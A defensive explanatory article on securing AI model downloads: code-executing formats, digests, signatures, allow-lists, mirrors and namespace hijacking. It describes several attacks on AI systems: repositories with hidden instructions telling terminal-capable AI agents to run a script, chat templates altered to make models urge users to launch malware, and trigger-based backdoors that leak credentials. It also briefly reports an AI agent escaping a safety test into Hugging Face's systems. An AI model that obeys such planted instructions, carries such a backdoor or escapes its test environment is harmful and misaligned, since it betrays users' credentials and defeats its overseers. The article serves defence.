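# Trusted sources for AI model downloads: allow-lists, Sigstore signatures and egress filtering

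## What is in a model download, and what can go wrong with it?

Most organisations that use machine learning models download them from a hub instead of training their own. A hub is a public site where anyone can open an account and publish models and datasets. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest hub. A file from a stranger can contain a program that runs on the machine that opens it, and a tampered model can behave differently from the one its users think they have.

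Three controls address this risk. An allow-list specifies the permitted sources, and the organisation's systems refuse everything else. A cryptographic signature identifies who published a file. Egress filtering limits which outside addresses a machine may connect to, which makes it harder for a harmful program to send data out. All three apply to artifacts, meaning any file or set of files published for download and use, such as model weights, datasets, container images and code packages.

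### From a name to weights in memory

A download usually begins with one line of Python:

`model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("Author/ModelName")`

The function belongs to Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. "Author" is an account on the hub, and "ModelName" is a repository, a folder of files with a recorded history of changes. Unless the programmer requests another version, the library first looks up the current version of the branch called "main", which the hub translates into a commit hash, a long identifier for one exact state of all the files. The library then downloads the configuration, which lists the type of network and its dimensions, and builds an empty network of that shape. Finally, it downloads the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training produced, and copies them into the network.

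The files also stay on disk. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the local cache stores the files under their hashes, along with one folder per commit and a list that matches each version name to a commit. Later runs can load from the cache without any network traffic, so a file swapped there does harm even if the repository on the hub is clean. The library does not check who "Author" is at any step.

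Besides weights and configuration, a repository normally holds a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model takes as input. Models built for conversation also have a chat template, a short script that puts each message in the layout used in training. Some repositories also contain ordinary Python files.

### Which of these files can run code

Some formats store weights only as numbers, but a file in pickle, Python's general-purpose format for saving objects, contains instructions. A small virtual machine inside Python follows them to rebuild the saved object. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions into three kinds: those that import a function, those that call it and those that alter an object already in memory. An attacker's file only needs to import the function that runs operating-system commands and call it with the attacker's command. The command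 runs while the file is loading, before anyone has prompted the model.

Hugging Face introduced safetensors to get rid of this problem, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025). A safetensors file contains a header with the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers, and contains nothing to execute. Transformers uses this format whenever a repository offers it. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes pickle as "known to be unsecure".

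GGUF is the usual format for quantised models, which are copies with lower-precision weights so that they can run on smaller machines. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* puts the number of quantised models on Hugging Face at over 180,000 in January 2026, about 88% of them in GGUF. A GGUF file contains the weights, the settings, the tokenizer and nearly always the chat template. The weights are plain data, but the template is a script, and Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes that it executes every time the model runs. Software that runs GGUF files should confine the template to a sandbox, where it can only arrange text. SGLang, a program for serving models, did not do this, and Cyber Security News reported that the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-5760, let a template run any code on the server.

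A template can do damage inside a sandbox too. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a search of 3.27 million public repositories that a security specialist named Düzgün reported in November 2026. The search found five malicious repositories, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the campaign Düzgün studied most closely, the attackers had added a Windows program after the weights in a GGUF file, in a part of the file that model software does not read. They had also altered the template so that the model began each answer with a command to extract and start the program. The computer could be infected only if the user ran that command. Three other repositories contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents with terminal access download and run a script on their own.

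Some model downloads also include ordinary Python files, which define an architecture that Transformers does not include. The library runs these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, and they then have the same rights as any other program the user starts. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code of this kind in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, 1.74% of the total, and in around 45,000 across five hubs. They also read some 600 developer discussions about the setting. Many developers thought it only allowed metadata to be loaded, and others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the model. SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* shows a June 2026 change to one function in Transformers. Until then, the function would run code from a folder on the user's own disk without the setting, even if the folder had come from the Hugging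 Face hub.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) argue, with strong evidence, in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that avoiding pickle and leaving `trust_remote_code` off is not enough. They found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run arbitrary code in Keras's "safe mode" and Skops, two systems whose makers promote them as safe ways to share whole models. Both systems store the model's structure as JSON, a plain text format. In one of the Keras flaws, the JSON could name an ordinary Python function as if it were a layer of the network, and Keras would call it. They reason that a file which can describe a whole model, including custom parts, needs a loader that turns descriptions into running code, and any gap in the loader's checks could let an attacker in. Formats that hold only numbers avoid this problem, but the code that defines the model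 must then come from another source, which the user also has to trust.

Digregorio and colleagues also uploaded their test files to Hugging Face, with permission. Hugging Face marked two harmful Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. Such labels influence people. When the researchers showed 53 practitioners the same loading code with safe mode off and then on, the average comfort rating rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10.

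### Digests, signatures and names that move

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. With SHA-256, the most common method, it is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file. The digest of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba5fb0, but capitalizing the first letter changes the start to 185f8db32271. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 digest, so anyone who has the right digest from a reliable source can check a 100-gigabyte download by comparing 64 characters.

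A digest identifies a file's bytes but not who made them. To show where the file came from, the publisher can use a private key to compute a digital signature from the digest. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. They still need to know whose key it is. Sigstore, a public signing service, addresses this by tying short-lived keys to login identities.

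Models also come inside container images. An image is a packaged file system that contains a program and the libraries and settings it needs, so it runs the same way on any machine. Images are kept in a registry, a server that stores artifacts under names and versions. Some registries are public, and many organisations run their own.

Names on hubs and registries are mostly mutable references, such as "main" on Hugging Face or the tag "latest" on a container image. The owner can point the same name to different files at any time, so two machines that run the same line of code a week apart may end up with different models. Pinning prevents this by requesting one exact version by its commit hash or digest. Hugging Face notes that its hashes must be given in full, because the seven-character abbreviation does not work. Without a pin, even a single load may mix files from different commits. According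 to a reply in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, the function for downloading a whole repository looks up the commit once and uses it throughout, but downloads of single files do not all do so.

### What can be false about a download

A user who types "Author/ModelName" relies on several beliefs at once, and each can be wrong independently of the others.

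| What is false | How it comes about | Control aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| The name is the one the user meant | A stranger registers a name that resembles a well-known one | An allow-list of exact account names |
| The account still belongs to the same owner | Someone registers an abandoned name and inherits the old references to it (namespace reuse) | Pinning, or a signature tied to the original owner's identity |
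| The bytes are those the publisher uploaded | The host, a cache or the network connection alters them | A digest or signature check |
| The publisher intended this release | A thief uses the publisher's password, access token or build system | A signature, if the thief cannot also sign; egress filtering for the damage |
| The publisher means well | The author planted the harmful code | An allow-list that leaves the author out; egress filtering for the damage |

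Signatures are most effective against altered files, but they don't stop a malicious publisher, who can put a valid signature on malware. Allow-lists protect well against lookalike names. They protect poorly against a trusted account that an attacker has taken over, because the name on the list is still correct. Siddiq and colleagues regard such takeovers as especially dangerous for another reason, which is that people are more willing to enable `trust_remote_code` for an author with a good reputation. Egress filtering only restricts what a harmful program can reach once it is running, and doesn't check the download itself.

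### The fake privacy filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, under the name openai/privacy-filter. On 7 May researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found malware in another repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter. This second repository was number one on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

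HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The only real difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script, `loader.py` or `start.bat`. The Python script printed fake training output, then used a function whose name suggested a checksum test to fetch a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, that command led to a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the command was stored on an outside site, the attackers could change it without editing the repository.

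HiddenLayer judged the popularity figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two machine-made patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. Download counts are no better as evidence, because a script can request the same file repeatedly. HiddenLayer gave no figure for infected machines, and the number of victims may be far below 244,000. But the ranking had already put the fake in front of people looking for the real one. Hugging Face removed the repository, and The Hacker News (2026) listed six more repositories with a similar script, all under one other account.

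The victims started the script by hand, so the attack did not rely on pickle or `trust_remote_code`, and safetensors weights in the same folder would not have prevented it. An allow-list that included the account "openai" but not "Open-OSS" would have blocked the download. A list of known bad files would have been weaker protection. The script in the six other repositories (digest beginning 6d5b1b7b) worked almost identically to the one in the fake privacy filter (digest beginning 6db01158), but a rule that blocked one by digest would have let the other through.

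Faked popularity has since become routine. In late November 2026, researchers at the software company JFrog found 175 Hugging Face accounts with 3,501 pages that directed visitors to malware disguised as game cheats. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reported that the accounts behind the linked GitHub repositories had given one another about 340,000 stars.

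### What researchers have measured

Pickle is still in use. *PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) found that monthly downloads of pickle models on Hugging Face were still rising as of March 2025. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained models that need pickle to load, and the most popular, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. Nearly all such files are harmless. Hugging Face's scanner had results for 8,859 of them and labelled 21 unsafe.

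Malicious uploads are rare. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and recorded every request the models made to the operating system. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of those. One was a 10-kilobyte file posing as a model of about 300 megabytes. When loaded, it opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker that lets the attacker run commands on the machine. It had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. Fourteen of the 41 made outbound connections, the behaviour that egress filtering targets.

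*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports a similar test on 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. It found 23 malicious files, or about one in 3,400, which is a similar though lower rate. The test covered only loading, and 19 of the 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's sample did their harm later, when the model ran, so it probably missed some. Ali and Case's count is also a minimum. On a subset of 10,000 models, they ran four conventional scanners, which inspect files without running them, and checked the alarms by hand. Eight models were malicious, and Ali and Case's system had caught five of them.

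Scanning alone is not a reliable way to keep out malicious models. In the same check, the four scanners raised a total of 565 alarms to find those eight models. Individual scanners detected between 29% and 93% of the 41 malicious models from the large scan. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, detected 56% of them, and in a separate test by Qin and colleagues it raised false alarms on a quarter of 706 harmless models.

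Warnings also have little effect once a model's name is in somebody's code. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public database had flagged as unsafe, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 code repositories. A flag does not prove that a model is malicious, and the most frequently named model was one that Hugging Face publishes for automated tests. The paper also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used the models. None of the patterns included a check on where the model came from, though this method would miss a check that only a handful of projects had written.

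## How do organisations restrict downloads to approved sources?

Few developers write code to check where a model comes from, so an organisation that wants this check has to build it into the systems that fetch the files. The protection an allow-list gives depends on what its entries specify, which can be a whole host such as huggingface.co, a publisher's account on that host, one repository, one commit, or the digests of particular files.

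### What each kind of entry leaves to trust

Approving a host allows downloads of everything on it. Besides its models, Hugging Face hosts 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, which are small AI applications. The organisation also relies on the host's security. Shivam reports in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that in early July 2026 an AI agent built on OpenAI's models escaped from a safety test and entered Hugging Face's production systems. Shivam mentions no altered models, but an intruder with enough access to a hub could swap files and leave their names unchanged. A host's owner can also change. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) refers to NVIDIA's expected purchase of Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

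Suppose a hospital wants to remove patients' names from clinical notes with OpenAI's Privacy Filter, the model that attackers imitated in May 2026. The hospital first approves the account "openai" on Hugging Face. This keeps out the fake but lets in everything that "openai" publishes, now or later, including models that nobody at the hospital has examined. OpenAI already publishes a popular pickle model there, so this entry also lets in files that can run code.

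The hospital then narrows the entry to the repository openai/privacy-filter. This blocks other OpenAI models, but the name still points to whatever is on the "main" branch that day. OpenAI might fix a bug, or retrain the model in a way that makes it miss one type of patient number. Someone who stole an OpenAI employee's access token could add a Python file. The hospital's machines would fetch any of these changes the next time they loaded the model, without a new approval.

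An entry for one commit prevents this, because every later change to "main" has a new commit hash. The hospital still relies on Hugging Face to return the files that belong to that commit, unless its own software recomputes the hashes after the download. So the hospital computes the SHA-256 digest of every file in the version it has tested and accepts only files with those digests. This blocks any later change made by OpenAI or Hugging Face, including security fixes, until someone approves a new set of digests.

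| Later event | Host | Publisher | Repository | Commit | Digests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger uploads a copy under a similar account name | Gets in | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| OpenAI publishes a different model | Gets in | Gets in | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| OpenAI, or a thief with its token, changes "main" | Gets in | Gets in | Gets in | Refused | Refused |
| An intruder at the hub swaps a file inside the approved commit | Gets in | Gets in | Gets in | May get in | Refused |

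None of these entries helps if the version the hospital tested was already bad. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's cyber security agency, likewise warns that checksums and digital signatures can confirm that a file matches the one at its source, but can't show whether anyone tampered with it before publication.

A list of digests must also cover every file. If the hospital lists only the weights, an altered chat template or tokenizer still gets in. A model's configuration can also refer to Python code in a second repository, which Transformers will download if the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`. The approval must then cover that repository too.

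Rules for containers work at the same levels and can allow a whole registry, one account, one image name, or one image by digest. An image's digest covers a list of the digests of all the image's parts, so a single value fixes the entire contents, but not anything the program downloads after it starts.

Datasets on Hugging Face have accounts, repositories and commits, as models do, so a rule for an account should specify whether it covers models, datasets or both. A poisoned dataset can do harm without running any code, by changing the behaviour of a model trained on it. Some large image datasets contain only captions and web addresses. A digest can detect changes to the list of addresses, but not to the pictures, which the sites' owners can still change. To keep such a dataset fixed, an organisation has to approve and store its own copy of the pictures.

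### Mirrors, proxies and cluster rules

The strictest way to enforce a list is an internal mirror, a store of approved copies that the organisation runs itself. Staff copy each approved artifact into it, and the network blocks all other machines from public hubs. Developers hardly need to change their code, because Hugging Face's download library reads the hub's address from a setting called `HF_ENDPOINT`, which an administrator can point to a mirror that answers the same kinds of request. A request for an unapproved model then fails because the mirror doesn't have it. Approved models also remain available if their publishers delete them.

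A mirror restricts downloads only if the network also blocks Hugging Face. Otherwise, a developer can change the setting back in one line. Someone must also copy every model and update to the mirror, by hand or with a script.

A caching proxy avoids most of that work by fetching files on demand. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* describes one such system, Artifactory, which gives developers a single place for the organisation's own models and for models and datasets from the Hugging Face hub. When someone first requests a public model, a caching proxy downloads it from the hub and stores a copy for later requests. Without further rules, the proxy stores whatever people request, so an organisation that wants an allow-list has to add rules that the proxy applies before it releases a file.

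Clusters need a separate rule for containers. Many organisations run their containers on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across a group of machines called a cluster. The Kubernetes admission controller accepts or refuses each workload before it starts. A basic rule refuses any image whose name doesn't begin with the address of the organisation's own registry. The rule can also require a digest instead of a tag such as "latest", and stricter versions check signatures.

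An image rule has no effect on what a container downloads later. The hospital could allow only images from its own registry and still run a container that fetches unapproved weights from Hugging Face each time it starts. It can avoid this by packing the weights into the image or by making the mirror the only source the container can reach.

### Hugging Face's Content Access Policy

A hub can also apply the organisation's rules itself. Hugging Face does this with its Content Access Policy, which is available only on the Enterprise Plus plan. According to Hugging Face's *Network Security*, the organisation's administrators first list the IP addresses from which their network connects to the internet. They and Hugging Face's engineers then verify the list by hand, presumably so that no customer can impose rules on somebody else's network. The administrators can then turn on two settings. One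 restricts the organisation's own repositories to visitors from the listed addresses, and the other requires everyone who visits Hugging Face from those addresses to log in and belong to the organisation.

With both settings on, Hugging Face requires visitors whose address is on the list to log in, through the organisation's own login system if the administrators have connected one. The Content Access Policy then determines what they can open. Automated jobs on the same network presumably need access tokens, which the organisation has to protect like passwords.

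The policy consists of rules that block content and a field called "Always allowed" for exceptions. A rule can cover a type of repository, everything from one account, a single repository, or a combination such as all Spaces from one account. By default, the organisation's users cannot see a blocked repository at all. Administrators can instead leave its description visible and block only the contents, so that a developer can read about a model before requesting approval.

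The feature allows everything by default, but administrators can reverse this. The hospital could block all models, datasets and Spaces, then add openai/privacy-filter as an exception. An earlier version of the Hugging Face page gave a similar example, in which an administrator blocked every Space except those from Meta's account, "meta-llama". The documentation describes no single switch that blocks everything by default, so if Hugging Face introduced a new type of repository, it might stay open until an administrator blocked it.

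Even with everything blocked by type, the policy's rules can't be more specific than a repository. The documentation lists no rule for a commit or a digest. If OpenAI or an attacker changed the files in OpenAI's repository, the hospital's machines would get the new files unless the developers had pinned a version in their code.

The policy also doesn't cover machines outside the listed addresses. A doctor's laptop at home or a rented cloud server with its own address can download public models without logging in. The setting that restricts access by address protects only the organisation's own repositories, so public ones stay open. A member who logs in from elsewhere is probably not covered either, because the documented sequence begins with the address. The policy has no effect on downloads from GitHub, other model hubs or a publisher's own website.

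Cloudsmith, a company that runs package registries for other businesses, sells a product that applies rules when a model enters the customer's registry. Cloudsmith's *Security policies for HuggingFace models* gives a sample rule with a list of trusted publishers, such as NVIDIA and Microsoft. If a model or dataset from Hugging Face comes from one of them, the product makes it available at once and skips all later rules. For everyone else, three more sample rules follow:

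- The first quarantines pickle and other risky file formats.
- The second quarantines models whose description names a forbidden training dataset.
- The third quarantines anything that Hugging Face's scanners have marked as unsafe.

Cloudsmith's publisher rule, which the company calls a whitelist, does not block unknown publishers. Their models still get in if they pass the other three rules. A customer who wants only approved publishers has to add a final rule that quarantines everything else. The order of the sample rules is also risky. If an attacker took over a trusted publisher's account and uploaded a pickle file, the product would release it without applying the format and scan rules. Putting those two rules first would avoid this but slow down releases.

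Cloudsmith's rules apply wherever a machine is, as long as the registry is its only source of models. Its publisher rule ignores files that staff upload directly to the registry, because these lack Hugging Face's information about the publisher, so customers need to control separately who can upload. The Content Access Policy needs no extra server and lets developers keep using the Hugging Face website, but whether it applies depends on where they connect from.

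### How a model gets onto the list

Approval usually begins when a developer requests a model. A useful request lists the repository, the commit, the purpose and the machines that will run the model. The security team should confirm that the account belongs to the publisher, for example by following a link from the publisher's own website. The description on the hub is poor evidence of ownership, as the fake privacy filter showed.

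Next, the team downloads the files to an isolated machine and scans them. The Australian guidance recommends quarantining outside data in this way and running automated tests for malicious content and poisoning before moving anything to internal systems. The team can also refuse pickle files at this point. Ali and Case's comparison of scanners showed that a clean scan alone is weak evidence that a file is safe. In Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), researchers at the security company F5 also warn against treating a hub's scans as a guarantee.

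Testing the model's behaviour also has limits. The same article describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to put a backdoor into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model ran inside a coding tool and encountered the trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. A tester who did not know the trigger would probably have noticed nothing. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

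In a joint paper summarised by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to check a model's signature to establish where it came from before they test what it does. If a model has no signature, they recommend recording its integrity as an open risk. This order is sensible, but a confirmed origin does not rule out a backdoor that the publisher put there or overlooked.

Someone must also read the licence. According to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026), licences for AI models have become complex, and many publishers write their own. A model that its publisher calls open may still have restrictions on use. Software can do part of the check by reading the model's description, as Cloudsmith's rule for training datasets does, but the publisher writes that description and may omit details.

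Finally, the team records what it approved and copies the tested files into the mirror. It should not download them again from the hub, because the repository may have changed since the test. CyberMaterial describes voluntary guidance from CISA, the US civilian cyber security agency, and its G7 partners that calls for a list of an AI system's models, datasets, software components, providers, licences and dependencies. The hospital should add to that list the commit, the digests, the date, the test results and the approver's name. If someone later reports malware in that version, the hospital can find every machine that uses it.

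The approval process takes time, though organisations do not seem to publish figures on how much. If an organisation approves specific digests, every new version needs approval again. Developers bear the delay while the organisation gets most of the benefit, so developers have a reason to bypass the process. Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint said in IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?* that the race to adopt AI leads people to move too fast and not fully inspect the models they bring in. This is one consultant's impression, but it is consistent with developers' incentive to avoid delay.

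Developers can often get around the list easily, by downloading a model at home and bringing it in on a drive, or by connecting a work laptop to a phone. The organisation then has no check on the model and no record of it, and may know less about its models than it would with a looser list that people follow. Cloudsmith's shortcut for trusted publishers is one response to this problem. A safer one is to approve popular models before anyone asks and to let developers try others on isolated machines without sensitive data. The hospital could then require approved digests only for systems that handle patient records.

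A short delay before approving new repositories can also keep out malware. A hospital that waited a few days would probably have heard that the fake privacy filter was malware before installing it. But delaying an update that fixes a known flaw does harm, so urgent fixes need a faster route.

### What national agencies advise

The most detailed official advice is the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate issued in October 2025 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It recommends models and data from "trusted and reputable providers where possible", but tells organisations to treat everything from the web as untrusted. It also recommends a registry of specific model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved, with new tests for each new version. Under this advice, approving a publisher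 or a repository is therefore not enough, because either would let in versions that nobody has tested. The guidance does not define a reputable provider, and organisations have to set their own priorities according to their risks. In the March 2026 revision, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added advice on quarantine for outside data.

Australia has also put parts of this into its Information Security Manual, a catalogue of recommended security controls. Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM September 2025 changes* (2025) added a control for storing models in a format that does not allow arbitrary code to run, which rules out pickle. Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025) added one control for verifying the source and integrity of models and weights, and another for training data. Neither control prescribes a method, so an organisation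 could use signatures, digests or some other check.

Joint guidance on datasets from the FBI and other agencies, published in May 2025, recommends digital signatures, secure storage and records of where data came from and how it has changed.

In the United States, CISA published a guide to open-source software for federal agencies on 30 July 2026. According to CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*, CISA asks agencies to judge whether a project is trustworthy before they approve a component, and to keep track of the component afterwards. CISA also wants a formal process of review and approval before adoption, according to Jamison (2026) in *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies*.

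CISA has separate advice for AI models, because a publisher can release a model under an open-source licence and keep the training data secret. Without the data and training details, an agency may be unable to tell whether someone manipulated the model. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that agencies should then treat the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and manage its risks more strictly. Most publishers of open-weight models do not release their training data, so the stricter treatment would apply to most models an agency might want to put on its list.

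## Why do allow-lists weaken over time?

An allow-list entry usually records a single decision about a model's name. Someone examines a model, judges it safe and approves "Author/ModelName", and the organisation's machines then accept whatever files that name points to. The entry stays in force even if the account gets a new owner, the owner uploads different files, or researchers find a flaw in the original files a year later.

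### Accounts that change hands

When a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, showed how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker finds a deleted account whose models still appear in other people's code, registers the name and creates a model with the old model's name. Code that requests "Author/ModelName" then downloads the attacker's files, even though the attacker has not stolen a password or broken into anything.

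If the publisher deleted the account with its models still in it, users may get a warning, because requests for those models fail with a 404 ("not found") error until somebody registers the name. A developer whose program breaks will probably look for the cause, but a program that downloads the model once a month may not run during that time.

Users get no warning when a model is transferred to another account. In Saraf and Balassiano's invented example, a company called Dentalligence buys another called DentalAI and moves its models to the Dentalligence account. Hugging Face answers requests for DentalAI/toothfAIry with code 307, a redirect to the new location, which download software follows automatically. Old code keeps working, so nobody edits it. DentalAI's administrators then delete their empty account, which frees the account name but leaves the redirect working. Once a stranger registers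 the name and uploads a model called toothfAIry, Hugging Face delivers the stranger's model instead of redirecting.

A hospital with DentalAI/toothfAIry on its allow-list would see no error at any stage. For months or years after the sale, the hospital would get the right model through that entry. Then, without warning, the next download would be a stranger's model.

Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models in their own catalogues. Google's Vertex AI puts a green check mark next to models that Google has verified as deployable. Several of these models came from authors whose Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the names and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell, which gave them control of the container where Vertex AI ran it, though that container had only limited access to the rest of Google's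 cloud. On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, the same method gave them the permissions of the endpoint, the service that runs the model for a customer, and with them initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They removed the harmful code after each demonstration, and they describe no attacks by criminals.

A cloud catalogue is in effect an allow-list that another company maintains, and its entries can also go out of date. A customer who blocks huggingface.co and uses only models from the catalogue can still receive files from a Hugging Face account that has changed hands, because the cloud provider downloads them. The problem can also spread between catalogues. Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns, offers thousands of models that came from Hugging Face, and Saraf and Balassiano found several there with names that anyone could register.

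The researchers also searched GitHub for code that downloads models from Hugging Face, extracted the model names and checked whether each author's account still existed. Thousands of repositories, including some from popular projects, referred to account names that anyone could register. These names also appeared in model descriptions, example notebooks and default settings. A default setting is easy to overlook because the program uses it only when the user doesn't choose a model.

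Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now scans its catalogue daily for orphaned models (those whose author is no longer on Hugging Face) and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them. This works well for names that nobody has claimed yet. But if the scan only checks whether an author exists, it would miss an attacker who registered a deleted name before the scan ran. Saraf and Balassiano mention no similar change at Microsoft.

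### Has Hugging Face changed its rule on old names?

Hugging Face has known about the weakness since 2023. Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* describes an earlier version of the attack, which used the old names of renamed accounts. The security company's researchers collected names from the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, tested which ones now redirected elsewhere, and found tens of vulnerable accounts. Hugging Face replied that it already had a mechanism to retire popular names, but the researchers registered "sberbank-ai", the former name of an account whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. Hugging Face blocked that name by hand after their report.

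According to The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking*, Hugging Face automatically retired the names of only the most popular models and datasets and had to retire others manually. Liav Caspi, a co-founder of Legit Security, doubted that this would work at scale. The Unit 42 tests support his doubt, since the researchers could still register names in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues.

Hugging Face does not seem to have announced a new rule since then. In mid-2026 a user with no connection to the company wrote in the forum thread *How to change your username* that they had found nothing in the public documentation on whether a renamed organisation's old name keeps redirecting, or for how long. Hugging Face may have improved the mechanism without announcing it, but organisations should assume that a stranger can take an abandoned name.

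GitHub is stricter in one case, that of "actions", which are ready-made steps for automated builds that developers share. GitHub's *Renaming a repository* says that GitHub does not redirect requests for an action after someone renames its repository. Any build that uses the old name therefore fails, and someone has to look up the new one. Hugging Face's redirects spare developers this work, so old names stay in use.

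A related problem is that Hugging Face forms a Space's web address by replacing the slash in its name with a hyphen, even though account names can also contain hyphens. Gu, Pu and colleagues point out in *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) that user/app-name and user-app/name therefore get the same address. An attacker could use such a clash to put harmful code into other websites that display the original Space. An allow-list that identifies Spaces by web address has the same weakness, so it is safer to list the full account and repository name.

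### Files that change after approval

A repository's contents can also change while its owner stays the same. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, which found five malicious ones. Two belonged to an account called Mir2k, which made its files dangerous only after uploading them.

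Mir2k published one model on 14 November and a second two days later, according to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*. Both GGUF files already contained a Windows program, hidden after the weights, that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, but nothing in the files would start it. On 26 November, Mir2k rewrote both chat templates so that the models would generate requests for the user to run the program.

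Suppose a hospital had tested the first model on 20 November. The model would have given normal answers. A virus scan might well have found nothing, because about half a megabyte of filler followed the hidden program and some scanners read only the last few kilobytes of a file. In the second model, Mir2k had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that scanners recognise. If the hospital had then approved the repository by name, its machines would have fetched the new template at the first download after 26 November. If it had approved only the tested commit, they would have kept the old template. The malware would still have been on the hospital's disks, but nothing in the model would have prompted anyone to start it.

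The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that they reached 2,807 before Hugging Face removed them all by 29 November. Düzgün notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so fewer than 2,807 users may have received the files. Some of those users received Mir2k's earlier version, which did not contain the harmful template.

Five repositories out of 3,273,389 is about one in 655,000. Ali and Case's rate of one in 2,600 was far higher, probably because they ran the models and looked for any harmful behaviour, while Düzgün scanned GGUF files for two particular techniques. Automatic warnings are more common still. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face's models, found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of more than four million models, or roughly 1.3%. A risky file format alone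 can trigger such a warning.

These rates cover the whole hub, including obscure uploads that few organisations would consider. An organisation that approves a few dozen models from well-known publishers will probably never receive a malicious update to any of them. The threat is serious enough to justify an automatic control such as pinning, but having staff inspect every repository each week would be hard to justify.

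Most later changes to a model are routine. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites earlier research on Hugging Face which found that, as a model ages, weight changes become rarer relative to documentation and configuration updates. This pattern could help an attacker hide a harmful edit to the chat template. In safetensors repositories the template is a small text file or part of the tokenizer's configuration, so the edit would look much like ordinary maintenance in the list of changes.

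### Exceptions and approvals that nobody revisits

Some entries are too broad and stay on the list after they are no longer needed. A developer at the hospital might need several repositories for a demonstration on Friday, and an administrator might allow all of huggingface.co until then. If the administrator forgets to remove the entry, nothing breaks and nobody complains. Someone who needed a blocked model would complain the same day, so lists tend to get looser over time.

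Criminals have also used Hugging Face to distribute malware unrelated to AI, which an exception for the site would let in. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a fake antivirus app called TrustBastion that told users to install an update, then fetched the malware from a Hugging Face repository. The repository received more than 6,000 commits in less than a month. After its removal, another appeared with the same code and new icons. An approved host can also be compromised. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder reached internal datasets and service credentials in July 2026, though the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

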